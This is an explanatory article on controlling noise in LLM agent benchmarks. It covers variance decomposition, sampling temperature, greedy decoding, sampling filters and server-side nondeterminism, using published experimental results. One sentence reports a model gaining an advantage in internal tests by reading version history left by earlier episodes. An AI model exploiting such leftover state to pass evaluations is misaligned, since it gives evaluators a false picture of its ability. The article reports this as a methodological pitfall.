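# Controlling variance when benchmarking LLM agents: temperature, step caps and stratified sampling of episodes

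## What an agent benchmark score measures and why it varies

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) joined to a program that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and act over many steps. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, each with an automatic check for success. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent receives a bug report from a public software project and edits the code, and it succeeds if the project's tests then pass. The headline score is usually the share of tasks the agent completes successfully. Companies quote these scores when they release models, and researchers use them to decide whether a new method works.

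An agent's score on the same benchmark can change from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that across ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, scores had a range of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Evaluators commonly try to reduce this variation in four ways: setting a low sampling temperature, limiting the length of each response, capping the number of steps, and choosing a sample of tasks balanced across difficulty levels or topics. Whether these methods work depends on the source of the variation, and some of them also change what the score measures.

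### A single episode

Suppose an agent is asked who was born first, the architect of the Sydney Opera House or the architect of the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. The program around the model, called the *scaffold*, puts the question and the permitted actions, such as "search" and "finish", into a prompt. The model responds with a search for the opera house. The scaffold runs the search and adds the resulting page, which names Jørn Utzon, to the conversation. A second search gives Utzon's birth year, 1918, and two more give Frank Gehry's name and birth year, 1929. The model then calls "finish" with the answer "Jørn Utzon". A scoring program compares this with the stored answer and gives the episode a 1; a wrong answer would have received a 0.

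The question, with its starting state and success test, is a *task*. One attempt at it, from the first prompt to the final score, is an *episode*, and the full record of model outputs, tool calls and tool results is the *trajectory*. A *step* is one model response and the tool results that follow it, so this episode has five steps. Counting only searches would give four, so the counting rule needs to be stated. A *run* is one pass over all the chosen tasks, with one episode per task. The *agent* is the model and the scaffold together, since neither could have answered the question this way alone. Some groups use other terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, uses "trial" for episode and "transcript" for trajectory, and many researchers call the scaffold a "harness".

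An episode can also fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent either calls a finish tool or runs out of budget. If the scaffold in the example had allowed only four steps, it would have stopped the model one response short of a correct answer. This is *truncation*, and under most scoring rules a truncated episode gets the same score as one in which the model didn't know the answer.

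### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. On a second attempt at the architects question, the draw might produce a search for "opera house architect", which returns a different page. The model writes its next query with that page in its context, and by the fourth step the two trajectories may have little in common. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated episodes often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

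Token sampling is the most obvious source of variation, but inference hardware also contributes. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they batch and parallelize the work. When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one is chosen, even if the software always picks the more probable token. Tools and environments add variation through slow responses, rate limits and timeouts. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, recalibrated the time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0 and got fewer timeouts and less measurement noise than in version 3.0. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some variation to the current date, which is silently inserted into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

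Some of the variation in scores may come from the scorer. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, regraded saved outputs from 108 long professional tasks five times with the benchmark's own code. Each output received the same verdict every time, so any variation between episodes in that benchmark arose before grading. A language model used as a judge may not be as consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used one to grade up to 64 episodes per question, so some of the inconsistency they attribute to the agent may come from the judge.

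Then there is the choice of tasks. Another set of questions, equally fair, would have given another score.

Together, these effects are large compared with those of the factors evaluators usually study. Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents in 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks, varying model size from 35 to 397 billion parameters, the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes, and the instructions from a bare task description to a full recipe. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

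All of this is *random error* if it raises the score on some occasions and lowers it on others, so that averaging over more episodes shrinks it. *Bias* shifts the score in the same direction every time, so running more episodes doesn't reduce it. If the scoring program accepts only "Jørn Utzon" and the agent always answers "Utzon", every episode will score zero. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell from these scores how much of the 53-point difference was grading bias and how much came from testing what was, in effect, a different agent.

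### Splitting the variance in two

For a benchmark of $n$ tasks that the agent attempts $T$ times each, the variance of the mean score has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$. The *between-task variance* $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks. It is large if the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others, and zero if all tasks are equally hard for it. The *within-task variance* $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the agent's score over repeated runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If success is scored as 0 or 1, this is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, a term that reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent solves the task half the time and is zero when it always or never solves it. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured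 score and the quantity it estimates, is the square root of the whole expression.

The denominators differ because repeating a task samples the agent's behaviour again but adds no new tasks. Running the architects question fifty times gives a good estimate of the agent's success rate on that question but no information about its success on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this split of the variance for language model evaluations from the law of total variance, and Mustahsan and colleagues give it in the form above for agents. The formula assumes that episodes are independent. Anthropic saw that assumption fail in some internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier episodes.

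Miller gives a simple example. If tasks are spread evenly from impossible ($p=0$) to certain ($p=1$), the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance in a single run comes from differences between repeated attempts at the same task. Real agents can be far from this split. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one agent fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. This gives a variance of roughly 0.006 within tasks and 0.105 between them. In *AgentLens* (2026), by contrast, a mid-range coding agent passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs and failed one in all five. All of the within-task variance comes from the other 16, which it passed in some runs and failed in others.

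Researchers often report the between-task share of total variance, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, as the intraclass correlation. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for the newer GPT-5. They conclude that single runs of GPT-4o at this level are essentially unreliable. But GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of those questions, and at that success rate the two variances sum to about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for an agent that solves half. A low share can mean that there was little between-task variance, and does not by itself mean a large error in the score.

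### These tasks, or tasks like these

How much of the formula applies depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the agent's expected score on the benchmark's own tasks, from *generalized accuracy*, its expected score on the wider population of tasks those tasks represent.

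For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so their differences in difficulty are the same in every repetition. The between-task term therefore drops out, leaving only $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$. For generalized accuracy, both terms count because the benchmark could have included other tasks. Between-task variance also affects the estimate of benchmark accuracy when the evaluator runs only a subset of the tasks, since the score then depends on which tasks were chosen. This effect shrinks as the subset approaches the full benchmark.

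The table shows how much standard errors, in percentage points, can differ for 100 tasks with Miller's evenly spread difficulties. The last column uses a common shortcut that treats all $100 \times T$ episodes as if each were a new task.

| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | All episodes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

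If any task is run more than once, the pooled figure is wrong for both targets. Miller warns against using it, but Mustahsan and colleagues report it as a standard error shortly before they give the correct decomposition.

The same gap appears in real data. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks and measured a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With these figures, the formula gives a standard error for benchmark accuracy of 0.021 after one run and 0.010 after five. For generalized accuracy, the standard error falls only from 0.046 to 0.042, because repeating runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only 87 tasks.

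Recent work uses both targets, and readers have to look closely to tell which one a result uses. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that improve themselves at scientific research, reports a score of 0.5053 for one agent, with a standard error of 0.0058. The formula for that standard error includes only the variance over repeated runs, so the small error applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar games, likewise treats its set of games as fixed and does not count differences between games as noise.

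Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this is seldom what people want. It suits a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to test knowledge of that list, but most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers. One always gets the same 50 right and the other always gets the same 52. The second model is certainly better on these questions, but the difference is very weak evidence about other questions, because a new draw of 100 would typically move either score by about 5.

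Wang is probably right about what most readers take a score to mean, but the wider population of tasks is hard to define. Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and benchmark authors pick tasks for convenience as much as for coverage. The standard error for generalized accuracy accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the omission of whole kinds of work.

### Reliability and comparability

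A standard error concerns *reliability*, which is whether the same test would give the same number again. It doesn't establish *comparability*, which is whether two numbers measure the same thing. An agent might fail the architects question every time with a cap of four steps and succeed every time with a cap of eight. Both results are reliable, but it would be a mistake to compare them as measurements of two models.

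Many things besides noise can make scores incomparable. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired some tasks and removed others that agents had come to solve too easily, so its scores are not on the same scale as those from version 3.0. Evaluators also treat unfinished episodes differently. Mustahsan and colleagues count a timeout as a wrong answer, whereas Wiedmann and colleagues give the episode no score. An agent that often runs out of time will look worse under the first rule, and repeating the test will not remove the difference.

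An agent's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual tasks change between runs. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times with each of five agents, and between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. The upward and downward moves largely cancelled, and the mean change from the originally recorded scores was 0.03 or less for every agent.

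### The usual settings in practice

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used typical control settings to study what happens when an agent's search tool returns misleading text. Most of their experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page. The agent could take at most 8 steps. The models they ran themselves used temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token, and could generate at most 400 tokens per step. Most of the HotpotQA experiments covered 300 questions, which the researchers drew with random seed 42, but they used only 100 for GPT-4o.

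They kept these settings the same whether the search tool returned faithful text, misleading text or nothing useful, so the scores are comparable across those conditions but not with HotpotQA results from an agent that had 20 steps.

The seed is a starting value for a random number generator, and anyone who reuses it with the same code and data gets the same 300 questions. The sample is repeatable but not stratified, since the paper describes no step that fixed the proportions of easy and hard questions. Seed 43 would have produced a different mix. For a single run scored 0 or 1, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall success rate. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the stored answer exactly on 33.7% of questions with faithful search results, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for generalized accuracy. Without useful results it scored 15.3%. The random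 selection of questions cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, though it could easily explain a gap of two or three points.

Evaluators fix a low temperature to reduce the within-task variance from token sampling. They limit output length so that one runaway response cannot use up the whole episode's time and money. A step cap stops an agent that keeps repeating itself without progress and gives every agent the same number of chances to act. Stratified sampling takes a set number of tasks from each difficulty level or topic, so that the sample doesn't end up with mostly easy or mostly hard tasks by chance.

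## Setting the sampling temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature can make an agent's score steadier because the agent picks its tokens less randomly, but this reduces only one of several sources of randomness. It can also make the agent better or worse at the tasks, by as much as 15 points in one large experiment. Many evaluators routinely set the temperature to 0 to get a steadier score.

### What the number does

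For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a *logit*. The sampling software divides each logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and then applies the softmax function, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the agent working on the architects question is about to write the first word of a search query, and the only candidate tokens are "Sydney" with a logit of 2, "opera" with 1 and "architect" with 0.

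| Temperature | "Sydney" | "opera" | "architect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$, so halving the temperature squares it. "Sydney" is 2.7 times as likely as "opera" at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*.

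The formula also shows that the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in two models. If a second model gave these tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities at temperature 1 would equal those of the first model at 0.5. The gaps between logits depend on how the developer trained the model, so setting every model to 0.7 does not ensure that they sample with equal randomness. The size of the gaps stops mattering only at temperature 0, where every model picks the token with the highest logit.

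### Miller's argument against cooling the model

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The argument rests on two small examples, both about a true-or-false test that the model answers with a single token.

In one of them, the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. As in the earlier example with evenly spread difficulties, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets right a question it used to get right 70% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. Half the questions are now always right and half always wrong. The within-task variance falls to zero, but the between-task variance triples to $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

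The other example starts from chances spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, as they might be for a better model. Their mean is 2/3 and their variance is 1/27, since an even spread of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$. Three quarters of the interval lies above one half, so greedy decoding turns three quarters of the questions into certain successes. The mean score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and the between-task variance rises about fivefold, to 3/16.

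| Chances of success at temperature 1 | Temperature | Mean score | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Even from 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| Even from 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The totals are the $p(1-p)$ given earlier for scores of 0 or 1. With $p$ as the mean of the success chances $p_i$,

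$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - p^2\right) + \left(p - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]\right) = p(1-p).$$

Temperature does not appear in this expression. Greedy decoding can move variance from one component to the other, but it can change the total only by changing $p$, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. In the second example, the total falls from 0.222 to 0.188 only because the model now scores higher.

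How this affects a score depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. For generalized accuracy, a single run of 100 evenly spread questions has a standard error of 5.0 points at either temperature. Sixteen runs at temperature 1 reduce the standard error to 3.1 points, but sixteen greedy runs leave it at 5.0 because they all return the same answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, summarizes the example as an increase in the estimator's variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which is true only in the limit of many runs. An evaluator who can do only one run loses no precision by using greedy decoding, at least in this example.

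Greedy decoding reduces the standard error of benchmark accuracy to zero, because the same questions get the same answers, but it estimates the accuracy of the greedy model. In the second example, every repetition would give 75% for a model that averages 66.7% at temperature 1. If users will run the model at temperature 1, the evaluator has replaced random error with a bias of 8.3 points, which more greedy runs would not reveal.

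Miller's examples are much simplified. An agent produces thousands of tokens in an episode, and taking the most probable token every time does not guarantee the most probable outcome. An agent that solves a task in nine sampled episodes out of ten could still fail it under greedy decoding, if the greedy trajectory resembles the failed episode. Greedy decoding therefore won't simply round an agent's chance of success on each task to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the examples can't be used to predict whether its score will rise or fall. The identity for the total still holds.

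Miller instead recommends leaving the temperature alone and reducing the within-task variance in other ways. For a test with one-token answers, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct token as the score, which eliminates that variance without changing the model's behavior. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length or calls tools before it answers, so for agents the remaining advice is to run each task several times and average the scores.

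### What temperature 0 is good for

Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the new temperature, and some other evaluators don't need to measure generalized accuracy. A team that tests its agent on the same 50 tasks every night wants to know whether yesterday's change to the scaffold broke anything. If a task passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday, the team wants to be able to attribute the failure to the change. Debugging is also easier when a developer can replay a failed episode and watch the agent make the same mistake. Both uses require the same input to give the same output, which inference servers often fail to do even at temperature 0.

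*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use the information a tool returns or fall back on what they remember. Soni gave every model the same 1,000 tasks, prompts and tools, and ran them all at temperature 0 to keep the records reproducible and to avoid confusing tool-use failures with sampling noise. Using the same temperature for every model also protects the evaluator from the suspicion of having chosen one that favors a particular model.

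The choice of temperature would matter less if models ranked the same at every setting. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven of their twenty models at a second temperature, and the ranking stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they varied role, topic and language, even though absolute scores under these variations shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But models in their benchmark choose between two defensible options, without tools or long trajectories, and the ranking of coding agents can change with temperature.

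### Temperature 0 on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model further trained on coding tasks, and Devstral-2 is a larger model that Mistral specialized for coding agents. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal program that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one that DeepSWE's developers used to train it. Each of these six agents ran ten times at the model's suggested temperature and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The table gives the mean score in percent and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

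| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
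| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

DeepSWE-preview lost 11.0 points in one scaffold and 15.2 in the other. A ten-run mean in this table estimates benchmark accuracy with a standard error of about half a point, so noise can't explain either drop. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems.

Devstral-2's results barely changed when its temperature was lowered from the suggested 0.2 to 0, but this was a small change. At 0.2, a token whose logit is 1 below the best is already about 150 times less likely than the best, so sampling was already close to greedy. DeepSWE-preview's temperature fell much further, from 1.0 to 0. Without a test of Devstral-2 at 1.0, we cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from the models and how much from the size of the temperature change.

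The effect on comparisons between models is worse than the effect on any single score. In R2E-Gym at the suggested temperatures, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points, so the extra training on coding appears to have helped. At temperature 0 it trails by 3.1 points, roughly four times the standard error of that difference. An evaluator who ran every model at temperature 0 would have concluded, from ten runs per model, that the extra training did harm.

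The gap between an agent's worst and best runs, which was 2.2 to 6.0 points, tends to grow with the number of runs. In ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 0.7 points would typically produce a gap of 2.2. The standard deviation doesn't grow as runs accumulate, so it is a better measure of whether temperature 0 made the scores steadier.

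Bjarnason and colleagues remark that the variance "never decreases" at temperature 0 and sometimes increases, and they cite the rise in standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent. In their table, four standard deviations went up and two stayed the same. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the increases need to be tested before they are attributed to temperature. For Qwen3-32B, the most striking pair in the table, the ratio of the variances is $1.2^2/0.7^2 = 2.9$. With ten runs on each side, an F-test requires a ratio above 4.0 for significance at the 5% level, and the p-value here is about 0.12.

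Across all six pairs, the average variance at temperature 0 is about 1.5 times the average at the suggested temperatures. If temperature made no difference, a ratio at least that far from 1 in either direction would still occur about one time in six. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of standard deviations runs from 0.9 to 1.6. So the data don't show that greedy decoding makes scores noisier. But the only reason for using it was to make scores steadier, and the data make it hard to believe that it cut these agents' standard deviation by more than about a tenth.

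These numbers can also be used to check Miller's mechanism. If episodes within a run are independent, the within-task variance is 500 times the variance of the run scores. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent this gives about 0.05 at either temperature, while $p(1-p)$ fell from 0.215 to 0.162. The between-task variance must then have fallen too, from about 0.165 to 0.11, whereas in Miller's examples it rises. These estimates are rough, with only ten runs per setting, but the same calculation gives no increase in between-task variance for any of the six agents. Miller's examples assume that greedy decoding eliminates within-task variance, and on real inference software it did not. Miller's other warning, that cooling a model can bias its score, fits the DeepSWE-preview results very well.

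### Loops, and agents that never finish

Low temperatures can hurt an agent by keeping it stuck. Suppose that on every turn an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to running another search and 0.2 to finishing with an answer, and for simplicity treat this as a choice between two tokens. At temperature 1, it has a 99% chance of finishing within 20 turns. At 0.5, the odds in favor of searching rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the chance of finishing within 20 turns drops to 70%. At 0.2, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the chance is 2%. A greedy agent always picks the more likely option, so it keeps searching until the scaffold stops it, unless something in the search results changes the odds.

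Something like this seems to have happened to the agent in *Scrouting* (Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explore a software repository and write a short report naming the files involved in a bug. A larger model then uses the report to fix the bug. On 450 held-out issues, the smaller model found the right files at a rate of 0.1104 with greedy decoding and 0.3058 at temperature 0.9. The greedy runs lost 24 episodes to infrastructure timeouts, and after adjusting for these, the rate at temperature 0.9 was 2.65 times the greedy rate.

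The gain came almost entirely from the model writing a report more often. It wrote one in 21% of episodes with greedy decoding and in 72% at a temperature of 0.9. The reports got somewhat worse, naming 43% of the relevant files on average instead of 52%. Multiplying the two figures for each setting gives the overall rates. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the number of reports again tripled, with hardly any loss of quality. A benchmark that scores a missing report as zero would make the model look unable to find files under greedy decoding, even though the reports it did write named a larger share of the relevant files. These results come from one fine-tuned model, and a larger general model may not omit the report as often.

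Loops are the more familiar symptom of a low temperature. Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, counted how often agents repeated an action, or alternated between the same two actions, in household tasks, science experiments and text games. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the agent repeated itself more at the lower temperature. Their setup differs from the usual one, though. They used diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, and they compared temperatures of 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.9 with 1.0, which are far from greedy decoding. They also found that less repetition did not always mean more success, since one method for choosing actions reduced repetition but completed fewer household tasks.

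*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines why low temperatures lead to loops. In one controlled experiment, a model explores branches from a common starting point, and with greedy decoding it keeps returning to the same one or two. The average looping count was 11.84, and accuracy was 44%. When the researchers changed the training data so that the correct next move had a clear margin over the alternatives, greedy decoding reached 100% accuracy without revisiting any branch. In the researchers' account, the loop starts with small errors in what the model has learned, and greedy decoding turns them into the same wrong choice on every visit. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop but doesn't correct the errors.

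Breaking out of a loop does not always raise an agent's score, which depends on what the agent does next. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that raising the temperature of Pythia-12B, an older open model, made its answers to factual questions less repetitive and more often invented. An agent that stops repeating a failed search may make up the result instead.

Not every agent performs worse at temperature 0. Soni reran one model, QwQ-32B, at a nonzero temperature, and its rate of correct tool use went from 75.47% to 75.60%, a difference of one task in 750. Records that degenerated into repetition fell from 34 in 1,000 to 22, which may be a real effect but could easily be chance. Soni infers that greedy decoding does not drive the benchmark's main conclusions. That seems right for this model, but Soni did not run the same check on the other 18 models on the leaderboard. The tasks also have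 only two stages, a decision about calling a tool and a final answer, so an agent has little opportunity to get stuck in a loop.

These studies provide good evidence that low temperatures encourage repetition, but much weaker evidence that they lower scores. The large losses come from DeepSWE-preview and the file searcher, both of which had special training for agent work, while the scores of Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B hardly changed. These results are not a safe basis for predicting how a particular agent will behave, so a small trial at both settings is better than guessing.

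### Too hot

Temperatures above 1 carry a different risk. A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them absurd at any given point, and a high temperature raises their combined probability. If one sensible token has a logit 15 above those of 100,000 absurd ones, the absurd tokens have a combined probability of 3% at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 2.

Most software therefore applies a filter that removes unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and *top-p* keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a given level, such as 90%. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such filters on SWE-bench Verified with agents built on Qwen3.5 models. At temperature 1, the filters' results were hard to tell apart. At temperature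 2, agents using top-p or top-k solved 0 of 100 tasks because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. With a filter called top-nσ, three models of different sizes each solved between 46 and 62 of the same 100 tasks.

The top-p filter fails because it works on probabilities that the temperature has already flattened. In one story that the researchers generated with a smaller model, top-p kept 4 candidate tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Top-k keeps at most a fixed number of tokens, usually 50 here, but when only a few of those make sense, flattening gives the rest too much weight. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within a fixed number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing all the logits by the temperature scales the gaps and the standard deviation equally, so the set of candidates stays the same at every temperature. In the researchers'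 writing tests, that set usually contained a single token, so an agent using this filter at a nominal temperature of 2 may be choosing greedily much of the time.

Few people would benchmark an agent at temperature 2, but top-p sampling can hurt performance at lower temperatures too. In the longest setting the researchers tested, with up to 500 steps, agents using top-p solved 46% of tasks at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. On programming problems, a reasoning model without an agent loop scored 12 points lower with top-p than with the other filters at temperature 1.3.

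The order in which a program applies the temperature and the filter also matters. The widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp by default filters first. On a test of long structured output, two Qwen3.5 models with top-p at a temperature of 1.5 scored 1% with the temperature applied first and 25% with the filter applied first, although "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95" describes both setups. A published temperature shows how an agent chose its tokens only if the report also gives the filter, its setting and the order.

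### Which temperature to use

Evaluators who compare several models generally use the same temperature for all of them, the value each developer recommends, or the value at which the agent will run in practice.

A common temperature, such as the 0 that Soni used for every model on the leaderboard, is simple to state and hard to manipulate. But it makes conditions less equal than it appears to, since models differ in the scale of their logits and in how their developers tuned them. It can also systematically favor some models. In the SWE-bench results above, a common temperature of 0 lowers DeepSWE-preview's score by up to 15 points but doesn't lower Devstral-2's. Such a comparison measures performance at that temperature, but readers will tend to take it for performance in general.

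Using the recommended temperature tests each model under the conditions its developer intended. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. By Google's account, an evaluator who sets it to 0 is testing the model outside its intended range. The drawback is that the score then depends on the developer's advice as well as the model, and a developer might recommend a temperature because it does well on popular benchmarks. Some models also come with no recommendation.

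For a company choosing an agent for its own product, the obvious temperature is the one it will deploy with, and this choice falls under Miller's exception. Mukunda NS and colleagues did this with their file searcher. They chose temperature 0.9 using other tasks and froze it before running the benchmark for their main result. Trying several temperatures on the test tasks and reporting the best would have inflated the score. However, results at a deployment temperature don't transfer well to someone who deploys the same model differently.

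For comparisons between models, running each model several times at its recommended temperature seems the best default. This avoids the worst distortions of a common temperature, and averaging the runs deals with the extra sampling noise, which greedy decoding did not do for Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. If the budget allows, a second set of runs at a common temperature would show whether the ranking depends on this choice. For a nightly check on a fixed list of tasks, a temperature of 0 is reasonable, provided nobody quotes the result as the agent's score.

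### Models that don't let evaluators choose

Users can no longer set the temperature on some hosted models. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 does not support temperature, top-p or top-k, and OpenRouter ignores any values sent for them. Anthropic's own interface returns an error if a request sets any of the three to a non-default value. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports from Google's documentation that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the same settings and that future generations will reject requests containing them.

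It is better for an evaluator if a server rejects the temperature setting with an error than if it silently ignores it. When the setting is ignored, the evaluation runs normally, and the paper reports the temperature of 0 from the configuration file even though the model ran at its default. A leaderboard that claims one temperature for all models may then compare greedy open-weight models with hosted models sampling at their default temperatures. Evaluators can check the documentation for the exact model and the service they use to access it, since two services can treat the same request differently. Evaluators can also run a crude test by sending one open-ended prompt twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at 1. If the responses vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

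An evaluation can't use a common temperature of 0 if it includes models that run only at the developer's settings. For those models, repeating the tasks is the only remaining way to reduce the noise from sampling.

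## Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt often produces different text because the logits change slightly from one request to the next. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### From a busy server to a different token

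Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 12.3 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts with 12.3, each addition gives 12.34, which rounds back to 12.3, so the total is 12.3. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and 12.3 + 0.16 = 12.46, which rounds to 12.5.

If this total is the logit of "Sydney" in the agent's search query and "opera" has a logit of 12.4, "opera" ranks first with the first order of addition and "Sydney" ranks first with the second. Real hardware keeps more digits while adding, so the ranking can change only when the two logits are much closer than in this example.

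The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To use its graphics processor (GPU) efficiently, a server handles requests from several users together in a *batch*. A large batch provides enough work for each GPU core to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, compute them on different cores, and then add the partial totals. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

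Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified dependence on batch size as the main cause of the variation. Batch size changes with the number of requests other users send. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives the same answer to the last bit, and ordinary text generation uses no operation that depends on which core finishes first. These facts contradict an earlier popular explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish.

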